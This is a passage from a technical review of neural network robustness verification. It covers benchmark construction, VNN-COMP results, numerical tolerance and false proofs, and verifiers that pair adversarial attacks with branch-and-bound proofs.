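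Each score combines instances at half of r* with instances at 0.9999r*, and very small networks with larger ones, so the scores do not show at which radii the verifiers failed. α,β-CROWN's twelve failures could all be at 0.999r* and above, or all on the widest networks. Troxell and colleagues have published the result for every instance, so anyone could separate the effect of radius from that of network size.

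### Moving the ball towards a known boundary point

Another construction comes closer to a controlled test. It uses networks that raise each hidden neuron's incoming value to a power d instead of applying a ReLU, so the margin is a polynomial.

1. Draw a random line through the input space and find a point p on it where the margin is zero.
2. Place the original input x₀ at an ℓ∞ distance of 0.02 from p, by moving every coordinate in the direction that raises the margin at p.
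3. Choose a buffer δ and set ε = 0.02 − δ, so that p lies just outside the ball.
4. Search the ball for any other point with zero margin, using 50 random starts, and discard the instance if the search gets close to one.

The last step is effectively an adversarial attack, so its failure to find an adversarial example doesn't prove that an instance is robust. The 22 polynomial instances in the suite were therefore only probably robust when the tests began, although α,β-CROWN later proved 16 of them robust. The other 203 labels are based on proofs or, for the 31 instances above, on exact optimisation.

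With d = 10, 100 inputs, 100 hidden neurons and a limit of 300 seconds, α,β-CROWN produced these results on five instances per setting:

| Buffer δ | ε | ε as a share of 0.02 | Time-outs (of 5) | Mean time when it finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.015 | 75% | 0 | 7.9 s |
| 0.001 | 0.019 | 95% | 1 | 6.6 s |
| 0.0001 | 0.0199 | 99.5% | 4 | 7.9 s |

Between the last two rows, the ball's radius grows by less than 5% while the time-outs rise from one to four. Such a small increase in radius can hardly explain the extra time-outs, so this is the most direct evidence so far that closeness to the boundary itself makes proofs harder. But each row has only five instances, so chance could account for the difference. The proofs that finished took no longer near the boundary than far from it.

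Raising the power d also caused time-outs. With ε fixed at 0.015, which is 75% of the distance to the known boundary point, α,β-CROWN never timed out for d up to 16, but it timed out on one instance in five at d = 18, two in five at d = 20 and three in five at d = 22. A high power can also keep the margin near zero over much of the ball, so these instances may have smaller margins as well as looser bounds. Increasing the number of hidden neurons tenfold or the number of inputs sixfold caused no time-outs.

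In a separate comparison with a 360-second time limit, the verifiers stopped finding proofs at different radii. On networks with d = 10, PyRAT timed out even at ε = 0.015. NeuralSAT proved instances at that radius in about 40 seconds but timed out at 0.018 and at every larger radius tested. α,β-CROWN succeeded up to 0.0198 and failed at 0.0199. The comparison used only one instance at each of the larger radii, but the results suggest that instances do not become hard for every verifier at the same distance from r*.

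### Five measures of difficulty

Troxell and colleagues also tried to explain time-outs on any instance, whether or not its answer is known. They calculated five quantities and called the set a difficulty profile.

- The sampled minimum margin is the lowest margin at a set of random points in the ball, some of them chosen near its surface.
- The relative gap measures how loose a crude relaxation is. The relaxation, interval bound propagation, passes a range of possible values from each layer to the next and ignores all connections between neurons. If M is the sampled minimum margin and L is the relaxation's lower bound, the gap is (M − L)/|M|, apart from a small constant that prevents division by zero.
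- The unstable fraction is the share of neurons that these ranges leave unstable.
- Local-region complexity is the logarithm of the number of clearly different gradients at the sampled points.
- The effective gradient dimension estimates how many inputs the margin depends on. It divides the squared sum of the gradient's absolute values by the sum of their squares and averages the result over the sample. A gradient of (1, 0, 0, 0) gives 1, and (1, 1, 1, 1) gives 16/4 = 4.

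In the paper's clearest cases, the second and fifth quantities seem to predict time-outs better than the first, which should be the best predictor if closeness to the boundary were the main cause. In the set of 90 MNIST questions, the last 16 have relative gaps of at least 200,000, several orders of magnitude above the rest, and Troxell and colleagues suggest that loose bounds are the main obstacle there. In a set of 30 questions about convolutional networks, seven have an effective dimension above 1,000, and at most two of the five verifiers could prove each of these. The measures also interact, since the unstable fraction had little effect on time-outs when the effective dimension was small.

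Troxell and colleagues also pool all the benchmarks and score each measure by how well it separates timed-out instances from solved ones. Neither this score nor the individual cases can rule out closeness to r*, because the sampled minimum margin is a poor measure of it. If the margin falls at the same rate in each of 50 inputs and reaches zero at one corner of the ball, the lowest margin among 1,000 random corners would typically be a little over half the margin at the centre. An instance at 0.9999r* could therefore appear comfortably robust on this measure.

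The relative gap also depends on closeness because its denominator is the sampled margin. With a lower bound of −1, the gap is 3 when the sampled margin is 0.5 and 101 when it is 0.01, although the bound is no looser in absolute terms. A strong link between the gap and time-outs could therefore come from loose bounds, small margins or both. The effective dimension can also reflect picture size, because it cannot exceed the number of inputs. An MNIST picture has 784 inputs, so a value above 1,000 also indicates that the pictures are larger.

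Another construction was meant to isolate the effect of loose bounds. Its margin is lowest at a corner of the ball, so the generator evaluates the corners and adds a constant that sets the lowest margin to a chosen positive value. The verifiers slowed down or timed out as the generator made the bounds looser, partly by using steeper functions. But steeper functions also make the margin fall faster outside the ball, so here too r* can move closer to ε as the bounds loosen. With a margin of 0.01 at the worst corner, r* is 0.01 above ε if the margin falls by 1 per unit of distance, but only 0.00001 above ε if it falls by 1,000 per unit. The paired networks separate the two effects better, because their r* stays infinite however loose the bounds become.

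### Harder instances with the same answer

Rewriting a network without changing what it computes also holds closeness fixed. Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen do this with Relusplitter (2025). According to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), the program makes stable neurons in an existing instance unstable, which gives an equivalent network that is harder to verify.

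A small example shows why this is possible. Suppose a neuron's incoming value s lies between 1 and 3 throughout the ball, so its output is simply s. Now replace it with

ReLU(s − 2) − ReLU(2 − s) + 2

At s = 1.5 this gives 0 − 0.5 + 2 = 1.5, and at s = 2.5 it gives 0.5 − 0 + 2 = 2.5. The output is always s, but the network has gone from zero unstable neurons to two. Every score is unchanged, so every margin and r* are unchanged too. If a verifier takes longer on the new network at the same ε, the distance to the boundary and the size of the ball can't explain the extra time.

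The competition's instances start from earlier benchmarks, including the MNIST set above and networks for avoiding aircraft collisions. The rewritten versions have three times the original time limit. Troxell and colleagues point out two limits of the approach. It varies only one source of difficulty, and it takes its answers from the original benchmark, so the robustness of a rewritten instance is unknown whenever the original's is.

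### Hidden counterexamples

Zhou and colleagues took the opposite approach to VeriStress-GT, building violated instances that look robust. For each of 26 small networks, they generated 20 random inputs with random labels and planted a counterexample near ten of them. Every coordinate of a planted counterexample differs from the original input by 98% to 100% of ε, so the point lies close to a corner of the ball.

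They trained each network with two goals. The first was to misclassify the planted points by a small margin, because a larger margin makes them easier for an attack to find. The training penalty therefore disappears once the wrong class leads by 0.01. The second goal was to classify correctly every point that PGD finds near any of the 20 inputs. The two goals conflict, and training on only the newest attack points tended to undo what the network had learned from older ones, so the researchers kept the attack points from the last 300 rounds. In tests on four settings, training without the older points left no counterexample hidden.

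After training, they attacked every instance again with PGD, using 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps each, and with AutoAttack, a standard combination of attacks. They kept a violated instance only if all these attacks failed, which left 206 of the 260.

The surviving counterexamples lie in very small pockets. On two networks the researchers examined, the nearest correctly classified point was on average only 0.00026 and 0.00073 from a counterexample, while ε was 0.5 and 0.2, respectively. If the pockets are about that small in every direction and the network has no other hidden errors, r* is just below ε, so the benchmark tests the narrow band above r* where attacks fail.

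Verifiers did badly in that band. With 100 seconds per instance, α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and PyRAT found no counterexamples in convolutional networks with one or two convolutional layers, though they did not wrongly verify any instance. They left all of those instances unsettled, so running time did not drop once ε passed r*. Results were better on some other networks. In networks with smooth sigmoid units, α,β-CROWN found 65% of the counterexamples when it split the ranges of the inputs and none when it split neurons, so how a verifier divides the ball can matter as much as where ε lies.

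Three verifiers also reported proofs for instances with known counterexamples. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT did so on two networks with average pooling, a layer that replaces each small window of values with its mean. Both use a library called auto_LiRPA, which handled average pooling as if the windows never overlapped or left gaps. Its developers corrected the error after Zhou and colleagues sent them the test cases. The 2023 version of Marabou reported false proofs on three networks, covering 29 of their 30 hidden counterexamples. Its developers suspect that the connection to an external solver is at fault, but the cause remains unknown. PyRAT and the 2024 version of Marabou reported no false proofs, and no verifier reported one on the 137 violated instances with ordinary convolutional or fully connected ReLU networks.

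The absence of false proofs on this benchmark is only weak evidence that a verifier is sound, because an unsound verifier can time out before it reaches a false conclusion. Zhou and colleagues showed this by inserting faults into α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT. When they made the program discard new cases at random, it claimed no false proofs until it was discarding at least 38% of them. Shrinking the ball and the ranges inside the network had no visible effect until the reduction reached 26%.

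VNN-COMP has used versions of SoundnessBench since 2025. According to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025), every instance in the 2025 version had a counterexample, so any claim of robustness probably came from a bug in the verifier.

### Rounding errors near the boundary

In all eight wrong answers on VeriStress-GT, a verifier reported a counterexample on an instance labelled robust. Marabou did this five times, NeuralSAT twice and nnenum once. Troxell and colleagues attribute many such errors to numerical tolerance, and found that several verifiers made them when ε was set to 0.999r*.

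Solvers work with rounded numbers, so they treat a condition as satisfied if it fails by no more than a small tolerance. Suppose the minimum margin falls linearly from 0.05 at ε = 0 to zero at r*. At 0.999r*, the margin is only 0.00005. If a solver is searching for a point with a margin of zero or less and its tolerance is 0.0001, it will accept the worst point in the ball even though the network classifies that point correctly. At half of r*, the margin is 0.025, and the same tolerance is too small to cause this error.

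A tolerance on the inputs has a similar effect. If r* is 0.05 and ε is 0.04995, a solver that lets each pixel exceed its limit by 0.0001 may return a point that is truly misclassified but lies just outside the ball. Ladner and colleagues explain that earlier competitions allowed such deviations when checking counterexamples. One verifier could therefore prove an instance robust while another returned a counterexample to it, and the organisers could in principle count both as correct.

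Since 2026, a counterexample must lie exactly within the stated limits, but the network's output may miss the required condition by up to 0.0001. A counterexample that needs this allowance does not count against a verifier that reports robustness. The organisers also specified which software runs the network, so that verdicts are repeatable. That software also rounds, however, so another program could give a different verdict on a point extremely close to the boundary.

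The labels in VeriStress-GT can also be wrong. When r* is 0.05, a ball of radius 0.9999r* ends 0.000005 short of the computed boundary. If the mixed-integer solver overestimated r* by more than that, the instance is actually violated and a reported counterexample could be correct. The constructions that do not need a solver avoid this risk.

A false proof is more dangerous than a false counterexample because it is much harder to check. Kai Jia and Martin Rinard drew attention to this danger in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020), as did Dániel Zombori and colleagues in *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (2021). Rounding can change more than the last few decimal places. In the single-precision arithmetic that many networks use, 100,000,000 + 1 rounds to 100,000,000. A network that adds 100,000,000 to a signal of 1 and later subtracts it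 therefore gets 0, while exact arithmetic gives 1. With weights like these, a proof about the exact network may not hold for the program that runs, even when ε is far below r*.

Greater precision can remove rounding errors but not software bugs. The pooling error in auto_LiRPA, for example, would have produced wrong bounds even with exact arithmetic. A bug can still depend on the radius. Troxell and colleagues found such a bug when they set ε slightly above the computed r*, so that a counterexample had to exist, and a verifier reported the instances as robust.

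The verifier, which the paper does not name, checked each wrong class but returned only the result for the last one. Just above r*, usually only one wrong class is within reach. Unless that class was last in the list, the verifier reported the instance as robust. Once ε was large enough to bring the last class within reach, the verifier gave the right answer despite the bug. The developers have since fixed the bug.

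## What verification competitions show

The annual competition VNN-COMP runs many verifiers on the same instances, most of which involve trained networks rather than networks built to test verifiers. Its results are observational evidence because the organisers do not vary ε to measure its effect. The people who propose a benchmark choose ε beforehand, often with the help of an attack or a verifier.

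### Rules and scoring

*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* reports that eight teams entered and one withdrew, leaving seven verifiers to compete on 16 regular benchmarks and nine extended ones. A benchmark joined the regular track if at least half of the participants voted for it. Each team chose one of three equally priced types of rented machine, some with a graphics processor and one with more processor cores. Teams fixed their settings before the organisers released the final test sets.

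A benchmark's proposer sets a time limit for each instance, and these limits can total at most six hours. For 200 pictures, that is at most 108 seconds each on average, whereas Bosman and colleagues allowed an hour per query.

A correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, regardless of speed. A wrong answer loses 150 points, and a time-out, an error or an "unknown" scores zero, so giving an uncertain answer raises the expected score only if the answer has more than a 93.75% chance of being right. The organisers then rescale the points so that the best tool on each benchmark gets 100. This makes one instance worth about 8 points on a control benchmark with 12 instances, but about 0.09 on a text benchmark with 1,080. The raw counts of solved instances are therefore a better guide to difficulty than the scores.

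### Robust, violated and unsettled instances

α,β-CROWN won in 2025, settling 2,575 of the 2,699 instances in the regular track. All of the 124 it left open were about image classifiers: 71 on CIFAR100, 27 on a benchmark from the team behind the verifier CORA, 25 on TinyImageNet and one on Metaroom, which tests small camera movements. The table gives its results on the main robustness benchmarks from both tracks.

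| Benchmark | Instances | Proved robust | Violated | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR100 | 200 | 100 | 29 | 71 |
| TinyImageNet | 200 | 137 | 38 | 25 |
| Vision transformers | 200 | 125 | 0 | 75 |
| CORA | 180 | 22 | 131 | 27 |
| Metaroom | 100 | 94 | 5 | 1 |
| Traffic signs | 45 | 0 | 43 | 2 |
| VGGNet16 | 18 | 17 | 1 | 0 |
| safeNLP (sentences) | 1,080 | 433 | 647 | 0 |

It left 201 of 943 instances (21%) unresolved on the seven image benchmarks. It resolved every safeNLP instance within 20 seconds, but the networks in that benchmark have only 30 inputs and 128 hidden neurons.

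The 2026 competition had 3,373 instances in its regular track. According to Ladner and colleagues, α,β-CROWN won again, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Another entry, SuperSimple, is a useful comparison because it never branches and instead runs PGD, then tries two incomplete bounds. It found 1,007 counterexamples, 85% as many as α,β-CROWN, but produced only 544 proofs, or 27% as many. A standard attack was therefore enough for most of the violated instances, but the two bounds could not prove most of the robust ones.

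These percentages are rough. SuperSimple has results on only 17 of the benchmarks, and the organisers rejected 14 of its answers. One easy benchmark, safeNLP, also dominates the count of violated instances. In 2025, it supplied 647 of the 1,082 counterexamples that α,β-CROWN found in the regular track.

A verifier that is good at proving robustness can still fail to find counterexamples. On the CORA benchmark in 2025, nnenum proved 19 instances robust, close to α,β-CROWN's 22, but found only 4 counterexamples, while α,β-CROWN found 131. PyRAT found 128 of them, so most of these instances were hard only for some tools.

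### Runtimes on the same instances

The runtimes for ACAS Xu, a set of small networks that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions, allow a direct comparison of robust and violated instances. The first 135 instances test each of three properties on 45 networks. α,β-CROWN takes about six seconds to start. It found all 41 counterexamples within 6.6 seconds, and most of its proofs took between 7.4 and 8.7 seconds. Excluding start-up, a counterexample took about half a second and a typical proof took one and a half to three seconds.

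NeuralSAT was less consistent. It usually found a counterexample in about 6 seconds and completed a proof in 18 to 20, but three counterexamples took it 66, 96 and 114 seconds, the last just inside the 116-second limit. nnenum found the same three in less than two seconds each. NeuralSAT was faster on two robust instances, taking about 20 seconds while nnenum took about 62.

Each ACAS Xu property fixes its own range of inputs, so these runtimes cannot be plotted against ε/r*. They still confirm that a verifier can take longer to find a counterexample than to complete most of its proofs.

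### What each verifier settles

The three highest-placed verifiers in 2025 had these results on four image benchmarks. Each cell gives proofs first and counterexamples second.

| Benchmark | α,β-CROWN | NeuralSAT | PyRAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR100 | 100 / 29 | 87 / 25 | 61 / 25 |
| TinyImageNet | 137 / 38 | 116 / 37 | 68 / 35 |
| Vision transformers | 125 / 0 | 67 / 0 | 83 / 0 |
| CORA | 22 / 131 | 21 / 131 | 20 / 128 |

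The tools found similar numbers of counterexamples, but on the first three benchmarks some tools proved up to twice as many instances as others. On TinyImageNet, PyRAT failed to prove at least 69 instances that α,β-CROWN proved at the same ε. Closeness to r* may have made those instances harder to prove, but it did not make them impossible to prove.

The rankings also change between benchmarks. NeuralSAT proved more instances than PyRAT on TinyImageNet but fewer on the vision transformers, where PyRAT must have proved at least 16 that NeuralSAT could not. In the 2022 competition, nnenum and another verifier, PeregriNN, both did well on fully connected networks, but each settled many instances that the other did not.

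When tools differ in this way, running several as a portfolio settles more instances than running any one alone, but the totals aren't enough to calculate how many more. On the vision transformers, α,β-CROWN proved 125 of 200 instances and PyRAT proved 83. Together they could have proved anywhere from 125, if α,β-CROWN proved everything PyRAT did, to all 200, if they overlapped as little as possible.

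One measure of a tool's value to a portfolio is its marginal contribution, the number of instances the portfolio could not settle without it. Suppose tool A settles six instances and tool B four, with two in common. Together they settle eight, so A's marginal contribution is four and B's is two. This measure undervalues strong tools that resemble each other, because two identical verifiers would both score zero. The Shapley value avoids this by averaging what a tool adds over every order in which the tools could join. A adds six if it joins first and four if it joins second, so its Shapley value is five. B's is three, and the two add up to the portfolio's eight.

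Under the more tolerant of the organisers' two scorings, PyRAT and α,β-CROWN together settled all 100 Metaroom instances, one more than α,β-CROWN settled alone. α,β-CROWN had 94 proofs and five counterexamples. PyRAT answered every instance, with 95 accepted proofs, three counterexamples and two wrong answers, so it must have proved the one that α,β-CROWN left open. However, a portfolio that simply accepted the first answer could have adopted PyRAT's two mistakes.

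### How the organisers settle disagreements

When two tools disagree, the one that reports a violation must supply a counterexample, and its answer is accepted if the counterexample is valid. If no tool supplies one, a claim of robustness is accepted and earns 10 points, even when no other tool can confirm it.

In 2025 the organisers found that the same counterexample could produce slightly different network outputs on different machines, so they published one set of results with an exact check and another with a tolerance of one millionth. Under the exact check, PyRAT received credit for 97 proofs and α,β-CROWN for five counterexamples on Metaroom's 100 instances, so at least two instances counted as both robust and violated.

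The choice of check mattered far more for SobolBox, a tool that samples the inputs and refines the most promising points. If it finds no violation, it can report the instance as robust, although its developer describes such answers as unsound. On safeNLP it reported 816 instances as robust. The exact check rejected 21 of these answers, while the tolerant check rejected 403, or about half.

A count of "robust" answers in the competition can include instances whose status is still unknown, as the CIFAR100 results show. The verifier NNV, one of whose methods offers only probabilistic guarantees, claimed that 190 of the 200 instances were robust. The organisers rejected 19 of those claims because other tools had found counterexamples, and accepted the other 171. α,β-CROWN, the strongest verifier, had found counterexamples for 29 instances, which leaves exactly 171 others. NNV therefore apparently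 earned points for all 71 instances that α,β-CROWN could not settle. Some of those 71 may not be robust, since the rules required only that nobody had found a counterexample.

### How benchmark authors choose the radius

Some benchmark proposers set the size of the region without running a verifier. The safeNLP proposers reworded each sentence in several ways, converted the versions into lists of 30 numbers and took the smallest box that contained them all. The traffic-sign benchmark tests nine combinations of picture and network at ε = 1, 3, 5, 10 and 15. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 43 of the 45 instances, so at least seven of the nine combinations already had counterexamples at ε = 1, and the sweep started too high to show where their answers change.

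Other proposers remove instances that are easy to settle. The α,β-CROWN team, which proposed CIFAR100, TinyImageNet and the vision transformers, dropped the pictures that a basic version of its own bound could prove robust. For CIFAR100, it kept some pictures with known adversarial examples, about 18% of the total, to expose false proofs. For the vision transformers, with ε = 1/255, it also dropped every picture for which PGD found an adversarial example in 1,000 restarts of 100 steps. None of the three verifiers that scored on that benchmark found a counterexample.

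A hypothetical data set illustrates which pictures such a double filter leaves. Suppose that 1,000 pictures have thresholds r* spread evenly between 0 and 10/255, and that ε is 2/255. The fast bound can prove safety up to half of each picture's r*, and the attack finds counterexamples at 1.1 times r*.

- The attack breaks the 182 pictures with r* below about 1.82/255.
- The bound proves the 600 pictures with r* above 4/255.
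- The other 218 pictures form the benchmark. For all of them, ε is between 0.5 and 1.1 times r*, and only 18 are violated.

Every time-out on this benchmark would occur within that range, even if being near the boundary did not make instances harder to verify. A good attack filters out nearly everything with ε more than a few per cent above r*, but a fast bound may leave instances far below it. If the bound could prove robustness only up to a fifth of r*, the benchmark would include pictures with ε as low as about 0.2 times r*. The filters select instances that neither fast method can settle, and whether these are close to r* depends on how good the methods are.

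Some authors adjust the property to be verified. For ml4acopf, a benchmark on predicting power flows in an electricity grid, they varied the perturbation size and the permitted error, and kept settings at which a simple PGD attack found no counterexample. α,β-CROWN later proved 58 of the 69 instances and found counterexamples to five, so the attack had missed at least five.

*Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* uses binary search to choose each picture's ε, which can bring it even closer to r*. The older image benchmark Oval21, which supplies some of Relusplitter's starting instances, reportedly also used binary search, as did a predecessor by Lu and Kumar (2020). If such a search runs a verifier at each radius it tries, it ends near the radius where the verifier's result changes or the verifier runs out of time. Like the searches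 of Bosman and colleagues, it therefore collects hard instances near that radius, whether or not other radii are just as hard.

### Selecting instances by runtime

A new benchmark in 2026, proposed by Konstantin Kaulen, selects instances directly by difficulty. Kaulen ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test pictures for each of six image classifiers, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per picture. For each network he drew two pictures that it settled within 10 seconds, two in 10 to 100 seconds, three in 100 to 1,000 seconds, and three that timed out. Time-outs make up 30% of the resulting 60 instances but only 5% of the original 60,000.

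The original runs are more informative than the benchmark because they cover all the test pictures rather than a filtered subset. The last column below gives the correctly classified pictures minus the proofs and the time-outs. It should roughly equal the share for which α,β-CROWN found a violation.

| Data set and ε | Network | Correct | Proved robust | Timed out | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
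| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | standard | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% | 10.9% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% | 10.8% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | standard | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% | 20.4% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | wide | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% | 21.8% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | standard | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% | 11.0% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | wide | 41.9% | 28.4% | 4.0% | 9.5% |

α,β-CROWN settled most of the correctly classified pictures on every network. That is what one would expect if difficulty were confined to pictures with r* near ε, but it would also fit a wider band of difficulty that happened to contain few pictures. Time-outs were rarer at 8/255 than at 2/255, so a larger radius does not by itself make a set of instances harder. The networks at the two radii had different training, however, and training for a larger ε may have made their bounds tighter.

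The first two rows use the same data set and ε. The wider network had more than twice as many time-outs, although the remainder hardly changed. If closeness to r* were the only cause, the wider network would have to have about twice as many pictures with thresholds close to 2/255. That is possible, but looser bounds on the wider network would explain the increase without any change in the thresholds.

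## Tools that combine attacks and proofs

The strongest competition entries already contain an attack. α,β-CROWN begins each instance by searching for a counterexample and attempts a proof only if the search fails. König (2025), in *Automated machine learning for neural network verification*, describes similar opening stages in α,β-CROWN and two other verifiers, Oval and VeriNet. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* adds details from the α,β-CROWN team. Together they give this sequence:

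1. An adversarial attack searches the ball for the picture with the lowest margin. If it finds a negative margin, the instance is violated and the run ends.
2. A fast incomplete verifier computes a lower bound on m(ε). If the bound is positive, the instance is robust.
3. If the bound is negative, the program tries to tighten it. The relaxation places a straight line under each unstable ReLU, and any slope from 0 to 1 is valid, so the program uses gradient ascent to look for the slopes that give the highest bound.
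4. If the bound is still negative, branch and bound splits unstable neurons and bounds the resulting cases in batches on a graphics processor. For small networks, the program can use an exact mixed-integer formulation instead.

Other verifiers follow a similar order. NNV first tests a fixed number of sampled inputs, then tries a loose relaxation, a tighter one and, where possible, an exact analysis. NeuralSAT can begin with a random attack. It then treats each neuron's on/off state as a true-or-false variable and learns from combinations it has ruled out.

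### One picture at three radii

A hypothetical input image illustrates which stage settles which instance. Its maximum safe radius r* is 0.050, and the nearest counterexample the attack finds is at distance 0.052. The fast bound can prove safety up to a radius of 0.015, and the tightened bound can prove it up to 0.025.

At ε = 0.010, the attack fails and the fast bound proves the instance robust. At ε = 0.065, the attack succeeds and the program never computes a bound. At ε = 0.048, the attack fails and both bounds are negative, so branch and bound has to close every case before the time limit.

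At a radius of 0.051, the first three stages end as they did at 0.048, with a failed attack and negative bounds, but a counterexample now exists and branch and bound has to find it. The program therefore needs branch and bound, its slowest stage, for radii between 0.025 and 0.052, which is from half of r* to 4% above it. These proportions are realistic for small networks, where relaxations often prove robustness only up to less than half of r* and a good pool of attacks overshoots r* by a few per cent.

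Some verifiers keep running attacks during branch and bound. *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations* (2023) describes one that runs 40 steps of PGD before the search starts. During the search, it tests the image that minimizes each relaxation and repeats a second gradient attack with random step sizes and momentum, which stops early if success seems unlikely. These extra attacks could end the run at a radius of 0.051, but not at 0.048.

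### Trying the likeliest wrong class first

A verifier can stop once it finds a counterexample, so it can save time by searching first where one is most likely. If a violated instance has 1,000 cases and only one contains a counterexample, the verifier checks about 500 cases on average in random order, but only one in a perfect order. If the instance is robust, the verifier must rule out a counterexample in all 1,000 cases, whatever the order.

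The simplest way to apply this is to order the wrong classes, because a counterexample for any one of them is enough to disprove robustness. *Eager Falsification for Accelerating Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (Guo, Wan and colleagues, 2021) ranks the classes by label affinity. The program first computes a range of possible scores for each class over the whole ball. The affinity of a wrong class is its highest possible score minus the lowest possible score of the correct class.

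In their example, the correct class scores between 1 and 14, and the three wrong classes can score at most 24, 8 and 0. The first two have affinities of 23 and 7, so the program tries them in that order. The third cannot reach the correct class's lowest score of 1, so the program discards it. If the program discards every wrong class, it has proved the instance robust.

Guo and colleagues added the method to four verifiers and tested them on the first 100 MNIST test images. The table shows the total times for one convolutional network with DeepZ, an incomplete verifier. The radii are on the 0-to-255 scale, and the last column includes ranking time.

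| ε | Proved robust (of 100) | DeepZ alone | DeepZ with ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 136 s | 5 s |
| 5 | 99 | 144 s | 9 s |
| 11 | 95 | 155 s | 27 s |
| 15 | 89 | 176 s | 90 s |
| 25 | 29 | 203 s | 209 s |
| 35 | 0 | 436 s | 441 s |

The gain comes from discarding classes. It is largest where nearly every picture is robust, which is where a faster search for counterexamples would help least. The largest speed-up in the study, 218 times, was on another convolutional network at ε = 5, where DeepZ alone needed 2,362 seconds to prove all 100 pictures robust. The ranking step took 10.5 seconds and DeepZ then needed only 0.2 seconds, so the ranking step's own bounds had apparently done almost all of the proving.

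Another verifier, Neurify, already discards impossible classes, so its results are a better test of the order's effect. Its largest speed-up was 4.55 times, but even that may overstate the effect, because Neurify also gained most at small radii, where few pictures have counterexamples.

The order in which a tool checks the wrong classes should matter most just above r*, where usually only one of them has a counterexample. If there are nine wrong classes and each takes equally long to check, a tool using an arbitrary order checks five on average to find that counterexample, compared with one if the order is perfect. At much larger radii, almost every wrong class has a counterexample, so it matters little which one the tool checks first.

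### Choosing which case to open next

Two recent programs apply the same idea to the cases inside branch and bound. Plain branch and bound opens cases in the order in which it created them. Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Branch-and-Bound Tree Exploration for Neural Network Verification*, instead give each open case a score for how likely it is to contain a counterexample:

score = λ · depth/K + (1 − λ) · p/p_min

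Here depth is the number of splits that led to the case, K is the number of ReLUs in the network, p is the case's negative lower bound, and p_min is the lowest such bound. The weight λ is 0.5 by default. A deep case scores higher because it has fewer triangles left, which makes its negative bound more likely to be genuine.

With K = 10 and p_min = −2.5, a case at depth 2 with a bound of −2.0 scores 0.1 + 0.4 = 0.5. A case at depth 4 with a bound of −0.5 scores 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3, so the program opens it later. In a network with thousands of ReLUs, a few dozen splits hardly change the first term, so the score depends almost entirely on the bound.

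A very negative bound can mislead the search, because it may come from a large relaxation error rather than a low true margin. ABONN, by Fukuda and colleagues, therefore adds a bonus for branches it has rarely visited, as Monte Carlo tree search does in game-playing programs. Oliva, the program in *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees*, has two versions. One always follows the highest score, and the other uses simulated annealing, which often picks a less promising branch early in the run and does so less often later.

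Oliva's test set had 690 instances, each with a time limit of 1,000 seconds. It included an ε only if plain branch and bound had to split at least once, which removed the easiest instances on both sides of r*. The table gives the number of instances settled.

| Program | MNIST (of 178) | CIFAR-10 (of 512) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain branch and bound | 161 | 115 |
| α,β-CROWN | 131 | 176 |
| NeuralSAT | 153 | 190 |
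| Oliva, highest score first | 162 | 377 |
| Oliva, simulated annealing | 152 | 358 |

Oliva's speed-up over plain branch and bound reached 81 times, but the median was only 2.2. On one instance, the version that follows the highest score took about 50 times as long as plain branch and bound. On violated instances from two of the CIFAR-10 networks, the median speed-ups were about 2.5 and 3 times. On robust instances, Oliva was about as fast as plain branch and bound, so most of the extra instances it settled were probably violated.

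Fukuda and colleagues found a similar pattern on 552 instances. On the three CIFAR-10 networks, ABONN settled 248 of 336 instances, while plain branch and bound settled 76 and α,β-CROWN settled 110. On the two MNIST networks, ABONN settled 149, slightly fewer than the 154 settled by plain branch and bound.

These comparisons probably overstate what the new order would add to a current verifier. The plain search in both studies has no separate attack stage, so one second of PGD might have found some of the same counterexamples. Both groups list a machine with eight processor cores and no graphics processor, which puts α,β-CROWN at a disadvantage. However, NeuralSAT began with an attack in Oliva's tests, and Oliva still settled 226 instances that NeuralSAT did not.

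On a CIFAR-10 network, ABONN was unexpectedly also faster on robust instances. If the program chose which neuron to split based only on the current case, the order in which it visited cases could not change the size of a proof. Fukuda and colleagues suspect that their order led the program to choose better neurons, and leave this for later work.

### Searching on/off patterns for counterexamples

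Branch and bound can also be used purely as an attack. *A Branch and Bound Framework for Stronger Adversarial Attacks of ReLU Networks* (Zhang and Wang, 2022) introduces BaB-Attack, which searches over the on/off states of the neurons instead of moving a picture along the gradient. The network is linear once every neuron's state is fixed, so the search cannot get stuck by following a misleading gradient. It could therefore avoid the problem that made PGD use about a million restarts on the ten-coordinate network.

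BaB-Attack starts from a pool of inputs that almost fool the network, which it collects with fast attacks. It searches from these using two methods common in integer programming. Diving fixes many neurons at once to jump to a deep case without checking the alternatives. Large neighbourhood search keeps most neurons in the states they have for a promising picture and searches over the rest. Both methods skip large parts of the ball, which a proof can't do, but this is acceptable in an attack because it only has to find one adversarial example.

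In the slides for the conference talk *A Branch and Bound Framework for Stronger Adversarial Attacks*, Zhang tests BaB-Attack on instances that no verifier could prove and that neither AutoAttack nor PGD with 500 restarts of 1,000 steps could break. BaB-Attack found counterexamples for some of them. It was faster, and often found more counterexamples, than a general mixed-integer solver. The developers have since built it into α,β-CROWN.

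In the invented picture, BaB-Attack might settle ε = 0.051, but at 0.048 it would search in vain.

### Shortening the proof itself

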